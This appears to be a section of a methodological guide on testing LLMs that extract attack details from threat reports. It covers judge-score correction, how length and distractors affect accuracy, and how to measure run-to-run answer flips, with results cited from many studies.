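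*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both rates on answers that people have labelled, then correcting the score. Let $s$ be the share of right answers the judge accepts, $c$ the share of wrong answers it rejects, and $p$ the share of all answers it accepts. The corrected accuracy is

$$\frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Huang and colleagues' published percentages imply that, when checking precision, their judge accepted 92 of 116 correct statements (0.79) and rejected 62 of 75 wrong ones (0.83). If the same judge accepted 70% of a new model's answers, the corrected share of correct answers would be (0.70 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.79 + 0.83 − 1), or about 0.85.

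The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the answers used to measure those rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this when comparing models. It also warns that corrected scores become unstable when the judge is poor, because the correction's denominator is then close to zero. In a test of length, the tester should check the judge separately in each length band.

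The rate at which people agree with one another is a realistic target for a judge's agreement with people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checked chatbot replies for rule violations, the judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels, and people agreed with one another on 88.9%. People should label without seeing the judge's verdict, and the judge's prompt should not reveal the expected label. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) found that judges agreed only weakly with people on true matches when the prompt revealed the label, though its samples were too small to show that this was the cause.

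### How bad scoring can imitate each failure

Incomplete reference answers can make a model seem to get worse as documents get longer. In the articles Huang and colleagues collected, the shortest set had 11.8 reference facts per 191 tokens (about 62 per 1,000), and the longest had 68.7 per 11,000 (about 6 per 1,000). The long articles may be less dense, but their annotators may also have left more out. Suppose a model lists ten true facts from each of two reports, and the reference answers contain all ten for the short report but only six for the long one. Its measured precision would fall from 1.0 to 0.6 even though it was equally accurate on both. Checking a sample of the answers marked wrong in each length band against the text would catch this.

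Scoring can also introduce inconsistency. If a model answers "Cobalt Strike" on one run and "Cobalt Strike Beacon" on the next, an exact comparison records a change that an analyst might not care about. A loose rule can miss a real change, such as a switch from APT3 to APT37. Scoring software can also give different results for identical output. Hakim and Song found that theirs paired answers with references in a different order each time it ran, which moved F1 by up to 0.0012. A tester can detect this by scoring the same saved answers twice.

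A model can look overconfident if the grading rule marks some of its correct answers wrong. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 90%, and 90% of its answers are correct. If the rule rejects one in five of those correct answers, measured accuracy falls to 72%, and the model appears overconfident by 18 percentage points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

The rule for scoring answers can also make confidence look more useful than it is. Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer answers lower confidence, and some matching rules also penalise longer answers. Low confidence then seems to predict errors because both depend on length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that this shared bias distorted comparisons of confidence methods. Of the seven scoring methods they tested, model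 judges were the least affected by length.

### What a test report must state

Someone who wants to repeat a test, or rescore it under another rule, needs to know:

- where the documents came from, their dates, how many fall in each length band, and which ones the tester used to adjust the prompt
- who wrote the reference answers, from what text, with what help from software, and how often independent readers agreed
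- when the model's training data ends, whether it had web access, and how it scored without the documents
- the matching rule for each field, including aliases, dates, empty fields and any thresholds, and whether matching stays within each report
- the scores under a stricter and a looser rule as well as the main one
- the version and prompt of any model judge, its error rates against people, and whether the scores are raw or corrected
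- the exact model, supplier, settings and prompts, any rules that discarded answers, and the full saved outputs

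## Testing whether length itself lowers accuracy

Comparing accuracy across length bands can show that a model does worse on longer reports, but it can't show that length is the reason. Longer reports tend to cover more complicated attacks, contain more facts to extract and mention more unrelated groups and flaws, and any of these could lower accuracy.

### Why long and short documents are hard to compare

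Tests on other technical documents also mix the effect of length with the effects of other differences between documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) had models look for errors in financial and legal documents. F1 was 0.58 to 0.60 on short research reports, 0.39 on insurance contracts and 0.10 on bond prospectuses, and the researchers concluded that longer documents degrade performance. But bond prospectuses also differ from research reports in language and structure. Regulatory documents were an exception to the pattern, with an F1 of 0.50, which the researchers attributed to models having seen similar text in training.

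Sometimes the model never receives the whole document. In *DEEPCHART* (2026), models had to extract figures from company accounts to draw a chart. F1 for those figures fell from 0.385 on ordinary inputs to 0.167 on complete annual filings. The filings may have exceeded some models' input limits, which would have cut off the relevant tables. A tester can check for this by comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the supplier's software reports receiving.

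Clinical records give a more useful comparison because their lengths are close to those of threat reports. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) grouped patient records into four length bands, ranging from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Accuracy fell only slightly with length for Llama-3.1-70B and two other models, but sharply for the much smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers warn that patients with long records also differ from other patients in ways besides record length. But every model was given the same records, so the results show that some models lose far less accuracy on long records than others.

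Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, argue that using documents at their natural length gives stronger evidence about cause, because padding or cutting a text can create problems of its own. Their short inputs came from SQuAD, which has questions about single passages, and their long ones from NarrativeQA, which has questions about whole stories. The F1 of one small model fell from 0.56 to 0.30 as inputs grew from 40% to 50% of its context window. All the inputs in that range were stories, so the switch between datasets didn't cause the drop directly. But longer stories may also have more characters and more tangled plots, so length may not be the only cause.

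### How to change only the length

To isolate the effect of length, the tester keeps the question and the evidence the same and changes the amount of text around them. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of financial filings, pads a short filing about one company to 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. A similar test could be run on threat reports.

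1. Choose passages that each contain everything needed to answer one question, such as which flaw the attackers used. Run the model on the passages alone, twice. The second run shows how many answers change when the input doesn't.
2. Add neutral filler, such as general prose about security that names no groups, flaws or dates. Search it for anything that could pass as an answer. Use several lengths, including those of the reports the team really reads.
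3. Keep the total length fixed and move the evidence to the beginning, the middle and the end.
4. Keep the length fixed again and replace some of the filler with distractors, which are passages that look relevant but give a wrong answer. In a threat report, these would describe other attacks and name real CVE numbers.

The tester should keep all the questions, including those the model gets wrong when given the passage alone. If the tester keeps only the questions the model gets right, some of those answers will have been lucky, and the score will fall on the next run even if nothing has changed.

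One precedent for the third step is Greg Kamradt's 2023 needle-in-a-haystack test, which hid one sentence in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. Models soon scored almost perfectly. "Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2024) found that models struggle with information in the middle of a long input.

Asking the same questions at every length also makes the test cheaper. Let $\delta$ be the drop in accuracy and $d$ the share of answers that change between right and wrong, in either direction. For the same 80% chance of detection as before, the number of questions needed is roughly

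$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% because 14% of the answers become wrong and 4% become right. Then $d$ is 0.18, $\delta$ is 0.10, and about 130 questions are enough. With different reports in each band, the tester would need about 290 questions per band.

A padded passage is still not a real report. To find out how much of the drop on real reports comes from length, the tester can run three versions of each one:

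- the relevant passages alone
- those passages with neutral filler, up to the length of the full report
- the full report

If accuracy is 90% on the first version, 86% on the second and 74% on the third, length accounts for 4 points of the drop and the rest of the report's content for 12. This split is reliable only if the passages are well chosen, since some excerpts, like the one about APT37, are misleading without their context.

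*Reading Is Not Using* adds a check that works on complete documents. The researchers replace one disclosure in a real filing with a neutral paragraph of the same length. They also edit both versions to remove any other passage that repeats the disclosure's figures. If the model's answer stays the same, it wasn't using the disclosure. On a threat report, the tester could remove the passages that tie a flaw to the attack. A model that still lists the flaw must have got it from memory, from a background mention or by guessing.

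### What filler does on its own

Du, Tian and colleagues ran the padding test on five models in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They used four kinds of task: adding up three variables from a list of 50, school maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming exercises. The evidence came first and the question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. That much filler is slightly longer than the longest threat report in the collection used by Mezzi and colleagues.

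They tried four kinds of padding on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the first, the filler was a set of essays, and in the second it was blank spaces. In the third, they masked the filler, which means that the software stopped the model from processing it at all. The model then had only the evidence and the question to work with, but the two were still 30,000 positions apart. In the fourth, the spaces came before the evidence, so that evidence and question stood side by side. The table gives the accuracy without filler and the percentage points lost with 30,000 tokens of it:

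| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| School maths | 88% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Exam questions | 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Programming | 57% | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |

Filler made of essays lowered accuracy more than filler made of spaces on every task, so the filler's content matters. But spaces alone still lowered accuracy by 7 to 48 points. Putting the evidence next to the question more than halved the loss on the task of adding variables but hardly changed it on exam questions. Distance from the evidence therefore explains only part of the loss.

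Much of the drop in accuracy also occurred at shorter lengths. Llama had already lost 59 of the 85 points on the variable-addition task with 7,500 tokens of essays. The average threat report in the collection has about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues state in their abstract that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% across the five models even when the models could perfectly retrieve the evidence, meaning find it and copy it out word for word. Their results support a narrower claim, because both figures match results for the two small open models, Llama and Mistral 7B, and they checked retrieval only on those two. In the case with the 85-point drop, Llama copied the text word for word only 83% of the time.

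Llama's exam questions are a cleaner example. It copied the evidence exactly for 97% of them, both with and without 30,000 tokens of essays, yet its accuracy fell from 63% to 39%. Even here, the copying was a separate run. A model that finds a passage when told to copy it may still overlook it when told to solve a problem. The masking test doesn't have this weakness, because the model had nothing else to look at. (For Mistral on school maths, copying out the evidence first and answering from the copy alone recovered most of the loss.)

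The three larger models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model, took only the test with spaces in between. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors adding variables at any length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score fell by 1 point on exam questions and 7 on school maths, while Gemini's rose by 6 on school maths.

Claude's accuracy on exam questions fell from 82% to 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its replies were probably in the wrong form or missing. Claude's results for adding variables and for programming are also identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Their study is good evidence that length alone harms small models, but much weaker evidence that it harms large ones.

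### Distractors and the position of the evidence

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out the relevant passages so that the model has less to read. The company therefore gains if customers believe that models handle long inputs badly. It published its code, so others can check the results, but it presents most of them in charts without exact figures.

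In the basic test, a model had to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a collection of essays or research papers. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. This suggests that models will miss attack methods in long reports, because reports often describe a method without using the term on the analyst's list.

Chroma then added distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week, and a distractor gave similar advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. A test with neutral filler alone will therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy on reports that mention several attacks.

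The models also failed in different ways when distractors were present. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong one. A patching team would much rather have an empty field than the wrong CVE number, so a tester should count missing and wrong answers separately.

Chroma tried 11 positions in the text, and position made no notable difference in this test. It did matter in another test, where the model had to copy out a long run of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. Models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Since the effect depends on the task, a tester can't assume that position won't matter in threat reports.

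All 18 models that Chroma tested did better when the filler's sentences were in random order than when the filler made sense. Chroma doesn't know why, but two testers who pad the same passages to the same length can get different results if they use different filler, so they should publish their filler.

Chroma also ran a test closer to ordinary use, asking models 306 questions about past chats. Models got each question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better on the short version. Besides being longer, the long version contains distractors and makes models search for the right passage, so the gap reflects all three. For Claude models, much of the gap came from replies that the answer wasn't there.

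### From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested much longer inputs. Roig works for the AI company Kamiwaza and used the company's RIKER method, which fills document templates with invented facts so that no model can have seen the answers in training. The study covers 35 open models, which anyone can download, but none of the leading commercial ones.

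Some questions were about one document, and others required combining facts from several. A third type, trap questions, were about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions to which the model gave a specific answer. Similarly, when a threat report covers a group that exploited no known flaw, the model should leave that field empty.

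Of the 35 models, 26 could also take 128,000 tokens. Their median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points. Only 11 models could take 200,000 tokens. Those 11 lost an average of 11.8 points by 128,000 tokens and 23.9 points by 200,000. The averages conceal large differences between models, as these five show. Each cell gives overall accuracy followed by the fabrication rate, in per cent:

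| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94 / 7 | 88 / 8 | 83 / 11 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91 / 12 | 80 / 17 | 72 / 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87 / 29 | 64 / 39 | 62 / 43 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86 / 18 | 83 / 10 | 57 / 47 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93 / 7 | 86 / 14 | 38 / 72 |

GLM 4.7 lost only 3 points by 128,000 tokens, then another 26 by 200,000. A team that tested it only up to 128,000 tokens would have missed the larger drop, so it makes sense to test at the longest input the team expects to use.

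At 200,000 tokens, every model fabricated on more than 10% of the traps, even at its best temperature setting. At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated on 1.2%, but the median rate was about 25%. Many models therefore often failed to leave a field empty even before length became a problem.

RIKER's longer inputs also contain more documents, so it doesn't test length alone. A question that requires a count across all the documents then has more to count. Since the documents come from templates, a longer input probably also contains more documents that look like the right one. The effect can be seen in the accuracy of Qwen3 Coder 480B, which fell between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens by 11 points on questions about one document and by 32 points on questions that combined several.

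The results also have little bearing on single threat reports, because RIKER's shortest input is longer than the longest report in the collection. The results are more relevant to a team that gives a model a whole folder of reports at once.

Roig ran every model at four temperatures, eight times each. Temperature zero gave the highest accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, but models fabricated less at a higher temperature in 53% of them. Most of these differences were small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points.

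Temperature had a larger effect on whether models finished their answers. At temperature 0, some models repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers at temperature 0, but in only 2% at temperature 1. Such loops were rare at 32,000 tokens, so a tester who runs everything at temperature 0 may mistake them for a decline in reading ability. It is better to report unfinished answers separately.

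### Tests in which length did little harm

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, padded questions from SQuAD, which can be answered from a single passage, and from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two. As the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini lost 2.5 points on SQuAD and 24.5 on HotpotQA.

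Dhara and Sheth conclude that combining facts is more vulnerable to filler. This is plausible, but their design allows another explanation. They kept only a 256-token window around the answer, which may have cut off the second passage that a HotpotQA question needs. With no filler, the model could still guess the most likely name in a short text. Each added passage brought more names, so guessing would have become harder even if the model never combined facts. Their filler also came from the same dataset, which makes it more distracting than blank space.

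The number of items a model has to process can matter more than length. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models up to 2,000 short items and asked for a total, such as how many film reviews were positive. They used only items that every model judged correctly when given that item alone. Success fell as the number of items rose, and at 2,000 items every model was right less than 20% of the time.

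To separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of items, they padded each item from an average of 136 tokens to 326, and success hardly changed. Across all their tests, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. When they compared only inputs with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

Part of this result comes from the scoring, which counts a total as correct only if it is exactly right. If a model judges each item correctly with probability $a$, and errors don't cancel out, the chance of a correct total over $n$ items is $a^n$. With $a = 0.99$, that is 82% for 20 items, 37% for 100 and 13% for 200. The success rate would therefore fall sharply with length even if the model judged the last item as well as the first. Extraction is usually scored with partial credit, so a model that finds 19 of 20 flaws still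 gets credit for the 19.

The padding was also easy to ignore, because it repeated the same few sentences about grass and sky between labels that marked it as irrelevant. The test shows that a model can skip obviously useless text, but not that it can skip a paragraph about another attack.

*Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) seems most at odds with the other findings. It tested 29 methods of extracting attack techniques from 90 threat reports on three large campaigns, and found that longer reports gave better results and that combining reports raised F1 by about 26%.

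Each method processed the reports one at a time, and Haque and colleagues then merged the lists, so the 26% gain did not come from a model reading a longer input. It is a relative increase in the median, from 0.48 to 0.60, across eight ways of using one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The 0.48 comes from an earlier study's datasets, so the reports differed as well as the method. The same comparison showed a 30% fall for 15 methods based on text classifiers.

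Merging also makes the scoring more lenient, as pooling reports before matching does, because an extraction that is wrong for one report can count as correct if it matches another.

The result for longer reports depends on the ranking method. Haque and colleagues ranked reports by the number of techniques a method correctly found in each. Suppose a method finds all three techniques in a short report and ten of the 20 in a long one. The long report ranks higher, although the method missed half the techniques in it. A team can use this ranking to choose which reports are most worth collecting, but it doesn't measure how accurately a model reads them.

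### Why the results disagree

Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. Large models lose little accuracy when they look up one fact in neutral filler, as GPT-4o's results with blank spaces and GPT-4.1's on SQuAD suggest. They lose more when they have to combine facts or pick the right passage from several similar ones. When they have to count every item in the input, the number of items affects accuracy more than the number of tokens. RIKER mixes all of these tasks, which helps explain its large losses.

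Model size matters too. The most striking drops from length alone occur in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the Finnish records show a similar divide between small and large models. A team that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep reports confidential, has more reason to worry about length than one that uses a large commercial model.

Extracting a flaw from a threat report can be any of these tasks. If the report names one flaw, the model only has to look it up. If it names six, the model has to match each flaw's number to the passage that says which attack it belongs to, and the other five are distractors. In Qian's tests, most of the wrong extractions were background mentions of this kind. Long reports probably cause errors mainly because they describe other attacks, and less because they contain more tokens. If so, a 20-page report on a single attack should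 be easier than a five-page round-up of ten attacks. Running the three versions of each report would test this.

### What is known about newer models

*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could extract web addresses and other indicators of compromise from 634 malicious scripts, the small programs that attackers use to get into a system. The models generally produced more unusable output and recovered fewer indicators when the scripts were longer.

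The results by script type are less clear. Recent JavaScript samples averaged about 326,000 tokens and PowerShell samples about 25,000, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher F1 on the JavaScript (0.65) than on the PowerShell (0.57). Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the JavaScript, where 56% of its replies were unusable, against 17% on the PowerShell. Kim and colleagues scored an unusable reply as an empty list, so some of what looks like poor extraction was a failure to answer. They also split scripts that were too long for a model and merged the findings, so the models did not always receive the longest scripts as one input.

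Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their main test. GPT-5 did best, averaging 82% of totals correct across all input sizes. But they left the most expensive models out of the padding test to save money, so their finding that length matters little doesn't cover these three.

None of these tests includes a GPT-6 model. Anthropic's warning that accuracy degrades as the number of tokens grows suggests the problem persists, but it includes no figure that a patching team could use. The team can measure the effect on its own model at a modest cost. Running 130 questions once each at 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens takes about 5.5 million input tokens, and adding a version with distractors at the same three lengths doubles that.

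## Measuring whether the same input gets the same answer

The padding test needs a second run of each passage because some answers change even when the input doesn't. The rate of these changes is also worth measuring on its own. Measuring it requires no reference answers, so a team can do it on new reports before anyone has read them.

### Running the test

1. Freeze everything that goes into the request. Use a dated model version, because a supplier can point a general name at a newer model. Save the exact prompt, the text of each report and all the settings, including the output limit and any reasoning level.
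2. Run each report several times, as separate requests. Spread the runs over different hours, since the load on the supplier's servers can affect the answers.
3. Compare the runs field by field, using the same matching rules as for scoring. Count unusable replies separately.
4. For each field, report the flip rate, the share of reports on which all runs agree, and the spread of the total score.

Freezing the request helps only as long as the supplier keeps the model available. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies that had used OpenAI models. They could run five and fully reproduced none. Testers should save every raw reply, because it may be impossible to generate it again.

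If a commercial service answers a repeated prompt from a cache, the model will look consistent although it ran only once. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, tested only models they could run themselves, partly because commercial services may cache answers without disclosing it.

When a field holds a list, the tester has to decide what counts as a change. Suppose the first run lists flaws A, B and C, and the second lists A, B and D. Under a strict rule, this is a flip. A softer measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, here 2/4, or 0.5. The strict rule suits a patching team, because the team would patch different flaws depending on which list it used.

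### Flip rate and agreement

In the earlier example of a model that scores 80 out of 100 on both Monday and Tuesday, 40 answers change between right and wrong, so the flip rate is 40%. Such an exact balance is plausible. If each of the 40 changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the two scores will be identical about one time in eight.

With more than two runs, the tester can average over all pairs. If a report gets $R$ runs and answer $k$ comes up $n_k$ times, the share of pairs that agree is

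$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{R(R-1)}$$

and the flip rate is 1 minus that. If seven of ten runs name one flaw and three name another, 48 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, and the flip rate for that report is 0.47.

Some papers define the flip rate differently, so a published rate is hard to interpret without its formula. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) uses the share of repeats that differ from the first run. In the example, the rate would be 3 out of 9 if the first run named the more common flaw and 7 out of 9 if it named the other. The rate for a single report therefore depends on which run came first, though these differences average out over many reports.

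A stricter measure is the share of items on which every run agrees. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes two versions, which Atil and colleagues introduced in 2024. One compares the raw text of the replies, and the other compares only the answers that software extracts from them. A patching team needs the second, since different wording does no harm if the CVE number is the same.

The share of reports on which all runs agree falls as the number of runs rises, so the tester has to state that number. If the model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one particular alternative 5% of the time for every report, two runs will agree on 90.5% of the reports, but ten runs will all agree on only 60%.

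Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend the intraclass correlation (ICC). It splits the variation in scores into $\sigma_b^2$, which comes from some questions being harder than others, and $\sigma_w^2$, which comes from repeated runs on the same question:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

In one comparison, two cases both have 73% accuracy, but one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, about 13% of answers in the first case and about 28% in the second change between right and wrong from one run to the next.

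The ICC is harder to interpret than the flip rate and less useful for comparing sets of reports, because it also depends on how much the reports differ in difficulty. A model that is right 99% of the time on every report has an ICC of zero, although only about 2% of its answers change between two runs.

### How large tests hide the changes

There is a simple link between flips and the spread of the total score. If the model gets a report right with probability $p$, that report adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number of right answers, and two runs disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. Let $f$ be the share of reports that change between right and wrong from one run to the next, and $N$ the number of reports. If changes on different reports are independent, the standard deviation of the score is

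$$s = \sqrt{\frac{f}{2N}}$$

With a flip rate of 40%, scores vary by about 4.5 points on a test of 100 reports but by only 0.6 points on a test of 5,000. A larger test gives a steadier score even when the same share of answers changes between runs.

Pinhanez and colleagues found this pattern when they gave several models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times at a temperature of 0.3. Llama 3 8B averaged 59.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but it gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on only 53% of the questions. For two other small models, the shares were 74% and 79%.

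The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with a stronger model. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the requirements.

### What the ten-run intervals leave out

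An interval built from total scores can have zero width even when individual answers change. The Monday and Tuesday runs would produce such an interval despite their 40 changed answers. Mezzi and colleagues, who built their intervals from ten total scores, treat zero width as a sign that the model returned the same output every time. By that standard, GPT-4o was perfectly consistent at naming groups when its prompt included a few examples, since its interval runs from 0.84 to 0.84.

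The interval's width also depends on the number of runs. Mezzi and colleagues warn that ten may be too few for a reliable interval. More runs would give a better estimate of the average and a narrower interval, but the chance of any one answer changing would stay the same. With a hundred runs, the interval would be about a third as wide as with ten.

A rough calculation shows how much run-to-run change is consistent with the published intervals. Suppose one report in ten changes between right and wrong from one run to the next. With 105 test reports, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.022 for a single run, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.007. An interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile is about 3.3 standard errors wide, or 0.02.

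Mezzi and colleagues found an interval of that width for the fine-tuned Gemini on campaigns (0.58 to 0.60), so their figures are consistent with about one answer in ten changing, which a patching team would notice. This estimate is rough because the published limits have only two decimals and the changes may not be independent. The score also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. Mezzi and colleagues may well be right that the models were inconsistent, but their intervals don't measure how inconsistent. The saved replies from the ten runs, if they still exist, would give the flip rate directly.

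The intervals also don't account for the choice of reports. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from rerunning the same questions, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning a fixed set of reports measures only prediction noise. With 105 reports and a score of 0.59, a 90% interval that accounts for the choice of reports would run from about 0.51 to 0.67. Estimating how Gemini would do on next month's reports requires that wider interval.

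Wang also shows that a few total scores give a poor estimate of even the prediction noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers. Testers who keep the answer to every question can compute the better estimate without extra runs.

### How many runs to do

Two runs per report are enough to estimate a collection's flip rate if it has enough reports. With 105 reports and a true flip rate of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 points. More runs per report reduce this error somewhat, but more reports usually reduce it further. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. When results vary much more between questions than between runs of the same question, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40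 runs each, although both use 400 runs.

Finding out which individual answers are unstable takes more runs. Suppose the model gives a different CVE number one time in ten. The table shows how often all the runs would agree and the answer would look stable:

| Runs | Chance of seeing no change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 4% |

Published recommendations for the number of runs vary because they serve different purposes. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the intraclass correlation stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used models to judge answers, ran each question 50 times and found little gain beyond about 20 runs.

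*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) settled on 50 runs after rating one image 5,000 times and finding that the curve of uncertainty against number of runs looked flat from about 50. But the uncertainty shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so the curve has no natural stopping point. Going from 50 runs to 200 still halves the uncertainty, and the right number depends on how much precision the tester needs.

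A reasonable plan for threat reports is to run every report five times, then run a random sample of 20 reports 25 more times. For 105 reports of average length, each step takes about 2 million input tokens. The first five runs measure the flip rate, and the extra runs on the sample show how many rarer changes the first five miss.

Repeated runs also help when comparing two models. Wang found that at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, prediction noise (variation between answers to the same question) tends to exceed data noise (variation from the choice of questions), so averaging several runs makes smaller differences detectable. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models scored separately have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the tester compares them problem by problem and averages repeated runs, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. Averaging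 matters more now that many suppliers no longer let users lower the temperature.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the model does not choose tokens at random, so identical token scores would produce identical answers and a fixed seed adds nothing. But the scores can differ slightly from run to run, which can change the answer.

1. The computer rounds as it adds. A model's scores come from very long sums, and the chip keeps only a few digits of each intermediate result. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, gives an example in a 16-bit format, which can store only whole numbers between 1,024 and 2,048. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253.4, which becomes 1,253, and adding another 23.4 gives 1,276 after rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,277.
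2. The order of the additions depends on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. As *Detent* (2026) explains, the software chooses how to divide up the sums partly by the size of the batch. A different batch can therefore regroup the additions for every request in it.
3. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The analyst can neither see this nor control it.
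4. The small difference usually has no effect, because one token is well ahead. If two tokens are nearly tied, it can put the other one in front.
5. If the tie came early in a CVE number, the model may go on to complete the number of a different flaw.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) measured the effect on a single chip. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most likely token on 1.0% of prompts. An extracted answer contains many tokens, and each one could change.

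In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues concluded in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that the same input gets different answers mainly because the server's load changes, and with it the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes this conclusion in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. If the whole batch stays the same, so does the result. He and colleagues rejected the common explanation among engineers, which was that the chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

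*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, according to a forum summary of the same title. With software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical. Such software is one remedy for inconsistency, though it is somewhat slower. The 80 replies differed in their text, but they did not necessarily contain 80 different sets of facts.

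In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions alongside varying sets of other questions on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. If a report names a single flaw, the model is probably close to certain and its answer should be stable. Probabilities are more likely to fall in the range that varies when a report names several flaws that could fill the same field.

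Fu and colleagues also expect longer answers to vary more, because they contain more tokens that can change. They didn't test this directly, but *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), in which models labelled software tests three times, offers some support. When the prompt called for written reasoning and gave no examples, GPT-4o's labels differed between repeats at least twice as often as with the other two prompts. Current reasoning models write a great deal before they answer, so their answers may also vary more.

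### How often answers change in practice

Flip rates differ between similar models even at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1. GPT-4.1-mini's answers varied on only 7 of the 29 questions at temperature zero, but the flip rate on one of them reached 50%. A model with a low average flip rate can therefore still be inconsistent on a particular report.

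Consistency depends on the task as well as the model. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) ran Mistral Large three times on each of two tasks. At temperature 0, the model's consistency rate was 97% on one task and 91% on the other. At temperature 1.5, the rates fell to 83% and 61%.

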